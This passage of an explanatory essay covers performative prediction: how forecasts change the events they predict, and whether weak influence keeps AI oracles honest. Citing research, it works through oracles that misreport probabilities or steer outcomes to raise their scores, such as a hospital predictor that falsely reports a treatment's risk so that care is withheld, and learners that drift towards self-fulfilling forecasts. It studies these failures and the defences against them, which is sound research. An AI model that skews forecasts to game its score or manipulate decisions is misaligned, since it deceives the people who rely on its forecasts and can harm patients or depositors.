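The slope at a consistent forecast determines whether repeated correction moves other forecasts towards it or away from it. Near 10%, one correction shrinks an error of one point to about 0.4 points, and near 90% it shrinks the error to 0.64 points. Near 60%, the error grows to 1.225 points. If the newspaper starts at 55%, it corrects its forecast to 53.8%, then 52.3%, then 50.5%, and after 15 corrections the forecast is within half a point of 10%. If it starts at 65%, it ends at 90%.

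The slope in this example never exceeds 1.25, so three different forecasts could each come true without readers reacting abruptly at any particular number. The curve only has to stay slightly steeper than the diagonal between 30% and about 77%. Heitzig's formula for the founder's start-up has a similar shape, with slopes of 0.49 at 10%, 1.17 at 80% and 0.79 at 90%. Influence of this kind doesn't look extreme at any single point, but it is several times stronger than anything in the school data, and it has to persist over a wide range of forecasts. Both the bank's curve and the founder's are invented.

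### One consistent forecast, 75% above the baseline

If only one forecast can come true, it may still be far from what would have happened without a forecast, although skeptics usually say the two will be close. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) gives a simple counterexample. An oracle predicts a company's profit, and investors and customers respond to the prediction. If the company would have made a profit of c with no prediction, it makes 70% of c plus 60% of the predicted profit.

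The slope is 0.6, so there is exactly one consistent forecast. Suppose c is 6. If the oracle announces 6, the company makes 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8, so the forecast is too low. Announcing 7.8 produces a profit of 8.88, announcing 8.88 produces 9.53, and the corrections continue in ever smaller steps towards 10.5. Only a forecast of 10.5 is accurate, but it leaves the company's profit 75% higher than it would have been without a forecast.

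How far the consistent forecast can be from the baseline depends on two things. Write p₀ for the baseline and p* for the consistent forecast. The distance from p₀ to p* is at most the distance from p₀ to f(p₀) plus the distance from f(p₀) to p*. The second of these is at most L times the distance from p₀ to p*, because p* is its own outcome. Rearranging gives

|p* − p₀| ≤ |f(p₀) − p₀| / (1 − L).

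The numerator is the error the oracle would make by announcing the baseline, and the denominator determines how much feedback can enlarge that error. In the company's case, the error is 1.8, and dividing it by 0.4 gives 4.5, which is the whole distance from 6 to 10.5.

If announcing the baseline changes nothing, the numerator is zero and the consistent forecast is the baseline, whatever the slope. This is why the drug trial looked so harmless. Assuming no change is reasonable when people would have acted on roughly the right number anyway, as the Wisconsin staff who already knew which pupils were at risk presumably did. In the company example, however, silence has the same effect as a forecast of 3, so people respond to an announcement of 6 as good news. An oracle is most useful when it tells people something they didn't know, which is also when announcing the baseline is most likely to change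 the outcome. The skeptics' claim that the consistent forecast is harmless is therefore weakest in those cases.

Feedback also magnifies changes unrelated to the oracle. Suppose f(p) = b + αp, where α is the slope and b is the probability the event would have after a forecast of zero. The consistent forecast is b/(1 − α). If outside news raises b by one point, an oracle must raise its forecast by one point to stay accurate, which adds another α points to the probability, then α², and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − α) points. With a slope of 0.9, news that raises b from 2% to 3% raises the consistent forecast from 20% to 30%.

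| Slope | Example | Effect of a one-point push | Corrections needed to remove 99% of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | The busy road | 0.56 points | 21 |
| 0.08 | Teachers' expectations in North Carolina | 1.09 points | 2 |
| 0.2 | The same, when the teacher keeps the child | 1.25 points | 3 |
| 0.6 | The company | 2.5 points | 10 |
| 0.9 | Illustrative | 10 points | 44 |

When the slope is negative, people's reactions partly cancel outside pushes, so the road's traffic is less sensitive to other news than it would be if drivers didn't react to the forecast.

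At a slope of 0.08 or 0.2, the multiplier is close to 1, and the skeptics lose almost nothing by ignoring it. But L is also below 1 when the slope is 0.9, so influence weak enough to leave only one consistent forecast can still have a tenfold multiplier, which nobody would ordinarily call a small effect.

### Retraining until the forecasts stop changing

Developers often update a predictive model by retraining it on recent data. If its predictions have changed people's behaviour, the new data reflect that change, and the retrained model will change behaviour again. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) worked out when this process converges. In their framework, a developer releases a model, collects data after people have reacted to it, fits the model that does best on those data, releases that one, and repeats the cycle. A model is *performatively stable* if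 retraining returns the same model. For a system that makes many predictions at once, a stable model is the counterpart of a consistent forecast.

Their condition for convergence is εβ/γ < 1. The sensitivity ε measures how far the data shift per unit change in the model, and corresponds to L. The other two quantities describe the loss function, the penalty that training minimises. Strong convexity, γ, measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around the best model, and a higher γ limits how far retraining moves the model. Smoothness, β, limits how quickly the loss's gradient can change when the model or the data change. If the condition holds, there is one stable model, and each round of retraining multiplies the distance to it by at most εβ/γ.

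For a single probability and the quadratic scoring rule, this condition is the same as Banach's. The best fit to the data is the frequency of the event, so retraining after an announcement of p gives f(p). β and γ are equal and cancel, so the condition reduces to L < 1. The multiplier also appears in one of the 2020 paper's examples, in which the probability that a coin lands heads depends on a known feature of the coin and on the model's prediction. If the feature alone would shift the chance of heads away from 50% by μ, the stable model predicts a shift of μ/(1 − ε), where ε is the sensitivity to the prediction. With a shift of 20 points and a sensitivity of 0.2, the chance of heads rises from 70% to 75%.

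The loss function matters more than the skeptics' verbal argument suggests. Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail if any one of the assumptions is missing, even when influence is tiny. In one of their examples, the loss is linear in the model's parameter, so the best fit to any data is an extreme value. The only stable model is at zero, but retraining alternates between −1 and 1 forever, however small the sensitivity. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) still gives the condition in its original form and offers no guarantee if one of the assumptions fails.

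Farina and Perdomo (2026) point out in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* that two very common methods, ordinary squared-error regression and logistic regression, don't meet the convexity requirement unless developers add a penalty for large parameters. But the requirement may be stronger than necessary. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) defines sensitivity differently and proves that retraining can converge even when the loss isn't convex. So violating the original condition doesn't mean that retraining will fail to converge.

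*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proved that when εβ/γ is even slightly above the threshold of 1, finding an approximately stable model is in general as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium, for which no efficient method is known. Below the threshold, retraining works, but the number of rounds it needs grows like 1/(1 − εβ/γ), the same expression as the multiplier, as εβ/γ approaches 1. The difficulty above the threshold comes from predicting many linked quantities together. For one probability with an unbroken reaction curve, anyone who knows the curve can find a consistent forecast to within a tenth of a percentage point by halving the range ten times, whatever the slope.

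Farina and Perdomo avoid the threshold by letting the developer choose at random among several models. They prove that for many standard learning methods, a random choice among the successive models becomes stable on average, with no assumption about how people react. This is a weaker kind of accuracy. On the road where a jam has a 90% chance if the forecast is below 50% and a 10% chance otherwise, no single forecast is consistent. An oracle could announce just under 50% on half the days and exactly 50% on the rest. Half of all days would then have jams, as forecast, but each day's forecast would be 40 points away from the actual chance of a jam.

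Even when there is only one stable model, an oracle trained to maximise its score may not choose it. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives cases in which retraining converges to the only stable model and that model has the worst loss of all.

### Laboratory markets with one right price

Economists have tested what people do when the slope is just below 1. In experiments by Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues (2009), groups of six people forecast a price for 50 rounds and earned more for accurate forecasts. The price depended on the group's average forecast, plus a little noise. A higher average forecast raised the price in some markets, with a slope of 20/21 (about 0.95), and lowered it in others, with a slope of −20/21. In both kinds of market, the only consistent price was 60.

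Groups in markets with a negative slope usually reached 60 within about ten rounds. With a positive slope, prices fluctuated widely and often stayed away from 60. The payoffs help to explain the difference. If the average forecast is 81 in a positive market, the price is 80, and someone who forecast 81 earns 98% of the maximum. In a negative market, the same average forecast produces a price of 40, and the same person earns nothing. So in the positive market only one price is exactly consistent, but a wide range of prices are almost consistent, and forecasters have little reason to leave that range. In *Are Long-Horizon Expectations (De-)Stabilizing?*, Evans, Hommes and colleagues likewise derive that asset prices are more volatile when this feedback is stronger.

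AI forecasters have shown a similar pattern. In *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025) ran the same experiment with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the positive markets, GPT-3.5 produced large swings that hadn't settled by the end, while GPT-4 quickly settled slightly above 60. In the negative markets, both reached 60 if they were given enough of their earlier reasoning.

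Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, tested 15 newer language models in a related market, also with a slope of about 0.95 and a fundamental price of 60. Some of the most capable models coordinated on 60, but others produced bubbles, defined as prices above 300 for at least three rounds in a row. When the researchers mixed different models in one market, identical set-ups sometimes stayed at 60 and sometimes produced repeated bubbles. Some advanced models that kept to the fundamental price when grouped with copies of themselves began to follow trends when the other forecasters did.

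Banach's theorem doesn't rule out every bubble in this market, because today's price depends on forecasts of *tomorrow's* price. Today's price equals the average forecast for tomorrow plus 3, divided by 1.05. If everyone expects 70.5 tomorrow, the price today is 70. If tomorrow everyone expects 71.03 for the following day, the price is 70.5, as forecast. The gap above 60, the only consistent constant price, can keep growing by 5% a round with every forecast correct, taking the price to about 175 after 50 rounds. There are infinitely many paths like this, even though the slope is below 1. A limit on prices rules them out in the long run, and probabilities have such a limit at 100%. But an oracle that publishes a series of forecasts, each affecting the event before the previous forecast is settled, could still follow such a path for some time.

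These markets are a poor model of most forecasts because the experimenters chose a slope close to 1. At a slope of 0.1, the same forecast of 81 would have missed by about 19 and earned nothing. The experiments do show that people and AI systems can fail to find the only consistent forecast even when they are paid for accuracy.

### Why a low measured slope doesn't settle it

Skeptics can use the uniqueness proof only if the curve's slope is below 1 even at its steepest point, but field studies measure an average slope. For probabilities, the average slope over the whole range can't exceed 1, because moving the forecast from 0% to 100% can't move the outcome by more than 100 percentage points. In the bank example, that change moves the outcome from 8.1% to 94.6%, an average slope of 0.87, yet there are three consistent forecasts.

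The average slope can be lower still. Suppose investors mostly ignore a start-up whose forecast is below 45% and mostly fund it above 55%. Its chance of success is 20% at forecasts below 45% and 70% at forecasts above 55%, and rises steadily in between. The average slope over the whole range is 0.5, but between 45% and 55% it is 5. The start-up has consistent forecasts at 20%, about 51% and 70%. A study that compared forecasts of 10% and 40% would find no effect.

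Decisions that depend on a cutoff are common, and they can make the curve very steep. If the estimated effect of Wisconsin's high-risk label is right, two pupils whose scores were 0.2 points apart, on either side of the cutoff, had graduation chances that differed by 4.8 points, a local slope of about −24. Farina and Perdomo treat Wisconsin as empirical proof that such jumps occur, which is too strong, since the confidence interval for the effect included zero. A downward jump like this one also couldn't create a second consistent forecast, although it could remove the only one. There can be more than one only if the curve rises steeply, as it does with the start-up's investors.

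Studies average over people as well as over forecasts. An average slope of 0.08 for teachers' expectations could mean that every child has a slope of 0.08, or that eight children in a hundred have a slope of 1 and the rest have zero. The effects are much larger for some groups of pupils, which suggests that the slope varies between children, but less than in the second case.

Small slopes can also add up when an oracle makes many related forecasts. Suppose there are 20 banks, and raising the announced chance of failure for any one of them by one percentage point raises the actual chance for all 20 by 0.1 points. A researcher who varied one forecast at a time would find a slope of only 0.1. But if the oracle raises all 20 forecasts by one point, each bank's chance of failure rises by two points, so L for the whole set is at least 2. If announcing 50% for every bank is consistent, then so is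 announcing 0% for every bank or 100% for every bank, as long as the reaction stays this strong up to the limits of the scale. This supports the commenter on Karnofsky's critique who doubted the power of a single number but was less sure about a great many.

Skeptics could instead measure the range of outcomes that f can produce, which doesn't involve L. A consistent forecast is by definition one of those outcomes, so all consistent forecasts must lie within that range. If the drug's chance of passing its trial stays between 27% and 37% whatever the oracle announces, any consistent forecasts are within ten percentage points of each other, however steep the curve is in places. To measure this range, researchers would need to announce very high and very low forecasts to people who believed them. The classroom experiments with false lists come closest to this, but they tested only optimistic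 forecasts, and only on teachers.

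## Does small influence keep a score-maximising oracle honest?

Honesty here means announcing a consistent forecast. When L is below 1, there is only one such forecast, but an oracle rewarded for accuracy generally won't announce it, because some other answer earns a higher expected score, even under a proper scoring rule.

### Two ways to raise a score

Under the quadratic rule, the expected score for announcing p is

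1 − (p − f(p))² − f(p)(1 − f(p)).

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) uses this split to explain why proper rules fail. The first penalty is for inaccuracy, and a consistent forecast avoids it. The second is for unpredictability. It is 0.25 for a coin toss, 0.09 for an event with a 90% chance, and zero for a certainty. A forecaster who can't affect the event can't change the second penalty, so they score best by being honest. If the forecast affects the event, the oracle can also gain by making the outcome more predictable.

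A small departure from the consistent forecast adds very little to the inaccuracy penalty, which grows with the square of the error. The penalty for a one-point error is only 0.0001. The gain in predictability grows in proportion to the departure, so a small enough departure from honesty raises the score. The exceptions are when the announcement has no effect near the consistent forecast, or when the consistent forecast is exactly 50%, where a slight change in the event's chance makes almost no difference to its predictability. The second exception applies to the busy road, where a score-maximising oracle would honestly announce 50% despite its large influence near that forecast.

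Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there is a reaction curve with L below 1 whose only consistent forecast is not the best-scoring one. Their proof uses curves with slopes close to 1, so it doesn't by itself show much about weak influence. Another of their theorems is a bigger problem for skeptics because it applies even to arbitrarily gentle curves. If a smooth reaction curve is drawn at random, then under fairly mild conditions the probability that the best-scoring report is consistent is zero, leaving aside reports of exactly 0% or 100%.

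### A worked misreport

The size of the misreport is easy to calculate when the reaction curve is a straight line,

f(p) = p* + α(p − p*),

where p* is the consistent forecast and α is the slope. Let d = p − p* be the amount by which the oracle departs from p*. The event's chance is then p* + αd, and the report is wrong by (1 − α)d. Putting these into the formula for the expected score gives

1 − p*(1 − p*) + α(2p* − 1)d − (1 − 2α)d².

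The part without d is the score for honesty. The term in d is the reward for making the event more predictable, and the term in d² limits how far it pays to go. If α is below 0.5, the score is highest where its derivative is zero:

α(2p* − 1) − 2(1 − 2α)d = 0, so d = α(2p* − 1)/(2 − 4α).

With a slope of 0.2 and a consistent forecast of 70%, d is 0.2 × 0.4/1.2, or about 0.067, so the oracle announces 76.7% and the event's chance rises to 71.3%. The expected score is 0.7927, compared with 0.79 for announcing 70%. If the consistent forecast is 90%, the formula gives 103.3%, so the oracle announces 100%. The event's chance is then 92%, and the expected score rises from 0.91 to 0.92.

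The next table keeps the consistent forecast at 70% and varies the slope. The figures are rounded.

| Slope | Best-scoring report | Actual chance after the report | Error in the report | Score gained over honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 65.6% | 71.8% | −6.2 points | 0.0036 |
| 0.08 | 71.9% | 70.2% | +1.8 points | 0.0003 |
| 0.2 | 76.7% | 71.3% | +5.3 points | 0.0027 |
| 0.4 | 100% | 82% | +18 points | 0.03 |
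| 0.6 | 100% | 88% | +12 points | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 100% | 97% | +3 points | 0.18 |

Once the slope passes 0.5, the d² term no longer penalises extreme reports, so the best report is always 0% or 100%. The report's error then shrinks as the slope rises, because the forecast has more influence on the event's chance. At a slope of 0.9, the report is only three points off, but announcing it has raised the event's chance by 27 points.

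A negative slope reverses the error. The rough slope for Wisconsin's high-risk label was −0.4. An oracle with that much influence, asked about a student with a consistent forecast of 70%, would announce a 65.6% chance of graduating. The lower forecast brings the student more help, which makes graduation more likely and the outcome easier to predict. The student benefits from this misreport, but the school has a less accurate number to plan with. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) finds a similar reversal in a model where a confident election forecast makes the favourite's voters stay at home. In that model, the best-scoring forecast understates the favourite's chances.

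### How far off can the report be?

For the quadratic rule, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the best-scoring report satisfies

‖p − f(p)‖ ≤ L‖p − u‖ ≤ L√((n − 1)/n).

Here n is the number of possible outcomes, p is the list of probabilities the oracle announces for them, and f(p) is the list of probabilities the outcomes then have. L is the Lipschitz constant, and u is the forecast that gives every outcome probability 1/n. The double bars stand for Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences. If L is below 1, the distance between p and the consistent forecast is at most the same bound divided by 1 − L.

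With two outcomes and a slope of α, the limit on the Euclidean error is α/√2. An error of x in the chance that something happens is also an error of x in the chance that it doesn't, so the Euclidean error is x√2. The limit is therefore α/2 in ordinary probability, or ten percentage points for a slope of 0.2. An oracle can reach this limit. With a slope of 0.2 and a consistent forecast of 87.5%, the best report is 100% and the actual chance is 90%. In Oesterheld and colleagues' two-outcome simulations, the worst cases reached the limit for slopes up to 0.5.

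They also simulated questions with five possible outcomes, using 1,000 random linear reaction functions, and dropped 52 because the calculation took more than two minutes. In the remaining 948, the average distance between the best-scoring report and the truth was 0.100, about the error of a report that is seven percentage points too high on one outcome and seven too low on another. The quartiles were 0.042, 0.076 and 0.138. The best-scoring report was on average 0.152 from the consistent forecast.

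The simulation didn't restrict L to small values, so these figures don't describe weak influence. The published averages imply that L was typically about 0.56, higher than any of the rough slopes from schools. The amount of influence predicted the error fairly poorly, with a correlation of 0.31. The position of the consistent forecast mattered more, as the formula for d suggests. The closer that forecast is to an even spread over the outcomes, the less the oracle gains by exaggerating.

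### A small error that always leans one way

The algebra gives the skeptics considerable support. At a slope of 0.08, the figure for teachers' expectations, the quadratic rule produces an error of at most four percentage points. In the drug trial, where the slope is 0.1 and the consistent forecast is 30%, a score-maximising oracle would announce 27.5%, and the real chance of a pass would fall to 29.75%. Most forecasters make larger errors than that for ordinary reasons.

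When the slope is small, halving it roughly halves the misreport but cuts both the misreport's effect on the event and the resulting gain in score to about a quarter. So the incentive to misreport shrinks faster than the influence. An oracle that learned only by trial and error might never discover that misreporting scores better. With a slope of 0.2 and a consistent forecast of 70%, it would have to try the honest answer and the best-scoring one about 50,000 times each before the difference in average score exceeded two standard errors. With a slope of 0.08, it would need about three million trials of each.

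An oracle that works out the consequences of its answers doesn't need the trials. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) lists several ways such an oracle might arise even if developers don't deliberately train it to use its influence. It might learn to search for the answer with the best expected score, or competition might favour systems that happen to exploit their influence. It might also learn from historical data, where its answers could change nothing, and then generalise in an unintended way once people start to act on them. Rubi and Johannes, who also worked on the 2023 theorems, stress that such data can't distinguish an oracle that ignores its influence from one that exploits it, since both would fit. The theorems are about oracles that do maximise their score, and don't cover how likely developers are to build one.

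Critics can also point out that the misreports won't cancel out over many questions. When the slope is positive, the oracle always pushes likely events towards 100% and unlikely ones towards 0%. Readers could partly correct for this by checking its record. If events announced at 76.7% happened only 71.3% of the time, readers would know to lower such forecasts, but doing so would change how they reacted, which would in turn change the oracle's best report.

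No such correction can recover the information the oracle loses near 0% and 100%. With a slope of 0.2, the best report is 100% for every consistent forecast of 87.5% or higher, and 0% for every one of 12.5% or lower. If the consistent forecast for a dam failure were 10%, the oracle would report 0%, and the actual risk would be 8%. Anyone deciding whether to evacuate the valley would want to know whether the risk was 8% or one in a million, and could not learn this from a report of 0%.

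The logarithmic score, which Oesterheld and colleagues note is equivalent to the loss used to train language models, avoids this failure because it imposes an infinite penalty if an event happens after the oracle gave it zero probability. In the dam example, the best report under this rule would be about 6%, with an actual risk of about 9%. This is much better, but the forecast still understates the risk by a third.

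### Can a better rule remove the incentive?

For a question with two outcomes, the error can be made as small as one likes by choosing the right scoring rule. Let G(p) be the expected score for announcing p when p is correct, g(p) the slope of G, and g′(p) the slope of g. The first measures how well the rule pays for a predictable event, and g and g′ show how that payment changes with p. Unless the best report is 0% or 100%, its error is

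p − f(p) = f′(p) × g(p)/g′(p),

where f′(p) is the slope of the reaction curve. For the quadratic rule, g(p)/g′(p) is p − 0.5, so the error is the slope times the report's distance from 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues use exponential rules instead, with g(p) = e^(Kp) for some constant K. The ratio is then 1/K at every forecast, and a large enough K makes the error tiny.

The drawback is that the stakes become very uneven. To keep the error within one point at a slope of 0.2, K has to be 20. A small mistake about an event with a 90% chance then lowers the expected score roughly nine million times as much as the same mistake about an event with a 10% chance. An AI system trained this way might forecast likely events carefully and unlikely ones badly. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under every rule with this kind of guarantee, the stakes become exponentially more uneven as the permitted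 error shrinks.

With three or more outcomes, even extreme stakes don't help. For any proper scoring rule and any sufficiently small L, some reaction function with Lipschitz constant L makes the highest-scoring report wrong by at least an amount proportional to L. Many important questions have more than two possible answers, such as how high prices will go or which of five candidates will win. This is a worst-case result, and the error on a particular question may be much smaller. The result also fits the skeptics' view that weak influence means a small error, as long as they don't claim that the error disappears.

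Chan models an auditor who is more likely to catch and fine a forecaster the further its report is from the truth. If the chance of being caught is the square of the exaggeration d, and the fine is c, the denominator in the formula for d rises from 2 − 4α to 2 − 4α + 2c. In the 70% example, a fine of 1 reduces the best report from 76.7% to 72.5%, and a fine of 10 reduces it to 70.4%. No finite fine removes the exaggeration completely while the scoring rule still rewards predictability.

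Chan proposes paying the forecaster a fixed fee and relying on the audit alone, so that the forecaster gains nothing by influencing the event. But the auditor has to know roughly what the right forecast was, and if the auditor knows that, it isn't obvious why anyone needs the oracle. Chan also acknowledges that it is unclear how to penalise an algorithm in this way.

Boeken and colleagues have a more practical idea for forecasts about repeated events. The trouble comes from the penalty for unpredictability, so they estimate that penalty and take it out. Suppose the oracle announces p for n independent cases with the same chance, and the event happens in a share s of them. Its penalty is

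(s − p)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1).

The subtracted term corrects for chance variation in s, so on average the penalty is (p − f(p))², which measures only the inaccuracy. An oracle that minimises it will announce a consistent forecast if there is one. Two cases are enough in principle, although the estimate will be very noisy. This could work for a system that gives thousands of similar students the same risk score, but it can't score a single forecast of an election or a war, because the event happens only once.

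### Making two predictors compete

Hudson starts with a hospital that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. Some patients have a 90% risk without the care and a 20% risk with it. No forecast is right for them, because a forecast above 70% brings the risk down to 20% and a forecast of 70% or less leaves it at 90%. The best-scoring forecast is exactly 70%, the closest the oracle can get to 90% without triggering the extra care. The patients therefore don't receive the care, and mortality is as high as it can be.

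The hospital could instead ask for two forecasts, one for each treatment. The honest answers are a 90% risk without extra care and a 20% risk with it, and both stay true whatever the hospital decides. But the oracle can still influence the decision. If it reports both honestly, the hospital provides the care, and the oracle scores 0.84 on average under the quadratic rule. If it says the risk with extra care is 95%, the hospital withholds the care, and the oracle averages 0.91 for correctly predicting a 90% risk without it. Nobody tests the false forecast, because it was about the treatment the hospital didn't choose. The computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2010 that this problem arises under every scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike, if a single forecaster advises someone who always picks the option that looks best.

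Hudson proposes asking two predictors and giving each one its own score minus the other's. If a decision makes the outcome easier to predict, both scores rise equally and their difference doesn't change, so neither predictor gains by steering the hospital. The hospital must also act on the more favourable of the two forecasts for each treatment. If one predictor forecasts 95% with extra care and the other forecasts 20%, the patient gets the care, and the first predictor scores 0.56 less than the second. If both forecast 95%, either could gain the same 0.56 advantage by switching to 20%. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the decision-maker takes the option they would choose if they knew the truth. Among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only this kind of zero-sum competition can achieve that, so the right incentive is unlikely to arise by accident.

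The proof assumes that both predictors know the same true probabilities. If one of them knew nothing and always announced 50%, it would score 0.75 whatever happened, and subtracting that constant from the other predictor's score would leave the other with the same incentive it had alone. Using two copies of one model makes the assumption more plausible, and Hudson tested this in a small simulated world with eight possible actions and eight outcomes. The training was designed to reward models for influencing the decision-maker's choice.

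Models trained without competition became very accurate about the actions the decision-maker chose. Their accuracy over all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. When models were trained in zero-sum competition, their accuracy over all actions and the quality of the decisions both kept rising. In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to manipulate. Competition between two slightly different versions of a model removed the manipulation faster than ending the reward for it. The result is encouraging, but the decision-maker was a short piece of code, and nobody has shown that the method works with real people or real data.

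The method also needs the list of options to cover every way the forecast could affect the outcome. In Hudson's example, a diner asks about restaurants but not about dishes, so a predictor could still affect what the diner orders, and therefore how the meal turns out. Splitting the options more finely helps, and the number of comparisons needed to find the best one grows only with the logarithm of the number of options. That suits a hospital choosing a treatment. But the founder's forecast reaches many investors, employees and customers, so each option would have to specify what all of them do.

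## If several forecasts would come true, what picks one, and is the choice harmless?

The newspaper's AI could announce a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a bank run, and any of the three would turn out to be accurate. Something has to determine which one it prints. Skeptics generally worry about this only if the AI is trying to bring about a particular future. They expect unintended self-fulfilment to be rare and mild.

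### What the score prefers

An oracle that picks among consistent forecasts by score will avoid the uncertain middle but has no reason to prefer calm to a run. Under the quadratic rule, 10% and 90% tie at 0.91, as they did for the founder, and 60% scores 0.76. Treutlein and Hudson prove in *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* that any strictly proper rule that gives the same score to a correct 10% as to a correct 90% favours whichever consistent forecast is closer to 0% or 100%.

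They also prove that other proper rules favour one outcome over the other. Their example amounts to the quadratic rule with one point deducted whenever the event fails to happen. The deduction doesn't depend on the forecast, so it doesn't change the best forecast for a forecaster who can't affect the event. But the newspaper's AI can affect whether a run happens, and with the deduction, a forecast of 90% scores 0.81 while 10% scores 0.01. If the developers instead deduct the point when a run does happen, the scores are swapped, so the choice of deduction can decide whether the bank survives.

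A score-maximising oracle wouldn't limit itself to consistent forecasts. Under the ordinary quadratic rule, its best low report is about 3%, which scores 0.922. It would instead announce 100%, which makes a run 94.6% likely and scores 0.946. The high report scores better because of how the curve happens to be shaped: a forecast can make calm at most about 92% certain, but it can make a panic slightly more certain than that. The oracle isn't trying to harm the depositors, but it does take the effect of its own forecast into account, so this isn't yet a test of self-fulfilment without intent.

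### Training that holds the outcome fixed

Suppose the newspaper's AI is announcing 10% and its training procedure considers 9% instead. If the calculation lets the chance of a run respond, the change raises the expected score by about 0.003, because readers become calmer. If the calculation holds the chance at 10%, the same change lowers the score by 0.0001. Programmers call this freezing of the outcome a *stop-gradient*. With the outcome frozen, the slope of the quadratic score is

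2(f(p) − p),

which is zero only where f(p) = p. Training raises the forecast wherever the event turns out more likely than announced, lowers it wherever the event turns out less likely, and can come to rest only at a consistent forecast.

Ordinary training already does this on average, as Treutlein and Hudson point out in *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*. The system makes a forecast, the event happens or doesn't, and the update treats the result as a given fact, so the dishonest 100% forecast disappears. Small updates also work where full correction failed. On the road with a slope of −1.5, moving the forecast a fifth of the way towards the outcome halves the error every time.

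That leaves 10% and 90%. As with repeated correction, which one the AI settles on depends on whether its forecast starts below or above 60%. If it learned from decades in which runs were rare, it will start low and settle at 10%. This supports the skeptics, since a system that starts from the historical record will usually reach the equilibrium closest to ordinary conditions. It is less reassuring if the oracle is first used during a crisis, or if a few chance failures push its estimate past 60%.

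Treutlein and Hudson prefer this kind of oracle to one that maximises its score, because its reports match its beliefs and it doesn't select among futures to serve a goal. They still think the safest oracles would predict only events that their predictions can't influence, because a consistent forecast can describe a very bad outcome.

The freeze can also fail without anybody noticing. A system that tries out many forecasts and learns which ones score best is exploiting its influence again. Developers can cause the same failure if they compare several training methods and keep the one whose models had the lowest total error after release, because they will tend to keep a method whose models steer outcomes.

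### A learner that doesn't know it has influence

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, described a simpler learner in a comment under John Maxwell's *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (2019). Each round ends in outcome A or outcome B. A forecast of A comes true 99% of the time, and a forecast of B always comes true. The learner treats the frequency of A as fixed and unaffected by its forecasts. It estimates that frequency from past rounds and forecasts A at the estimated rate.

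Suppose it forecasts B in a share s of the rounds. B then happens in all of those and in 1% of the others, a total share of

s + 0.01(1 − s),

which is larger than s unless s is already 1. The learner raises its estimate of B, forecasts B more often, and sees more of it. Kosoy's conclusion is that it will end up forecasting B all the time. It has no goal and no idea that it is causing anything, yet the outcome that confirms itself more reliably wins.

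How soon this happens depends on the learner's memory. If it re-estimates the frequency using only its latest large batch of rounds, the share of A forecasts falls by 1% per batch and halves after 69 batches. But if it weighs all its experience equally, as a Bayesian with Kosoy's assumptions would, each new round counts for less than the one before. Halving the share of A forecasts then takes about 10³⁰ times as much data as the learner already has. For any realistic period, the early rounds would matter far more than the 1% advantage. If forecasting A produced A only 90% of the time, a thousandfold increase in data would be enough to halve the share, so the drift could matter in practice.

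Kosoy's argument is therefore right about which forecast the learner eventually settles on, but a poor guide to how quickly it does so. It does show that the learner will settle on B whether or not B is good for anyone. For example, if a crash always follows a forecast of a market crash (B), but calm only usually follows a forecast of calm (A), the learner drifts towards forecasting crashes, which then happen.

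### Can a predictor leave itself out?

Maxwell's essay proposed a way to avoid the problem. It suggested that a machine like the "Predict-O-Matic", a powerful prediction machine from a story by Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, would by default be a "dualist", meaning that its model of the world might include a box that makes predictions but would not treat that box as itself. Maxwell compared it to a stock analyst who thinks a company is overvalued. To publish a forecast that stays correct once people read it, the analyst has to notice that the column will move the price and then search for a column that would still be right. A machine that just maps data to predictions has no reason to do that extra search.

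Maxwell offered $100 for a clear account of what could go wrong. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger replied that training favours simple models. A machine that learned enough about itself would store its prediction method twice, once as the method it uses and once as a fact about a machine in the world. Merging the two would make the model simpler. Maxwell wasn't persuaded that using the same machinery for both would mean the machine recognised itself, and the exchange ended there.

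Lukas Finnveden agreed that a machine trained on a fixed set of past events would probably stay a dualist, because its predictions can't change the data. But Finnveden objected that if developers score it on live predictions, models that happen to account for their own influence will do better, and training will select them. Maxwell accepted that this was possible but said it was closer to reinforcement learning than to the intended design. Finnveden worried that developers might not notice the difference, since both methods look to them like checking predictions against results.

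Demski's example doesn't need any special training. A person keeps asking the machine what they will do, and tends to do what it predicts. This makes the person slightly more predictable, so the next predictions are more accurate, and the person follows them more closely. The process arrives at a self-fulfilling forecast even though neither the person nor the machine is searching for one.

A commenter called Bunthut won the prize for showing that even a crude belief about the box can be enough to determine the forecast. Suppose the machine believes that the box on the desk makes whichever self-fulfilling prophecy leads to the most paperclips, and someone asks how likely their digital records are to last 100 years. The answer depends on how much effort the person puts into protecting them, which depends on the forecast. People who expect to lose their files print more on paper and need more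 paperclips. The machine therefore concludes that the box would give the lowest probability that would be correct once announced, and announces that probability. Bunthut doesn't explain why the machine would hold such a strange belief, which makes this exact case unlikely. But once the machine held the belief, it would never find evidence against it in its own record.

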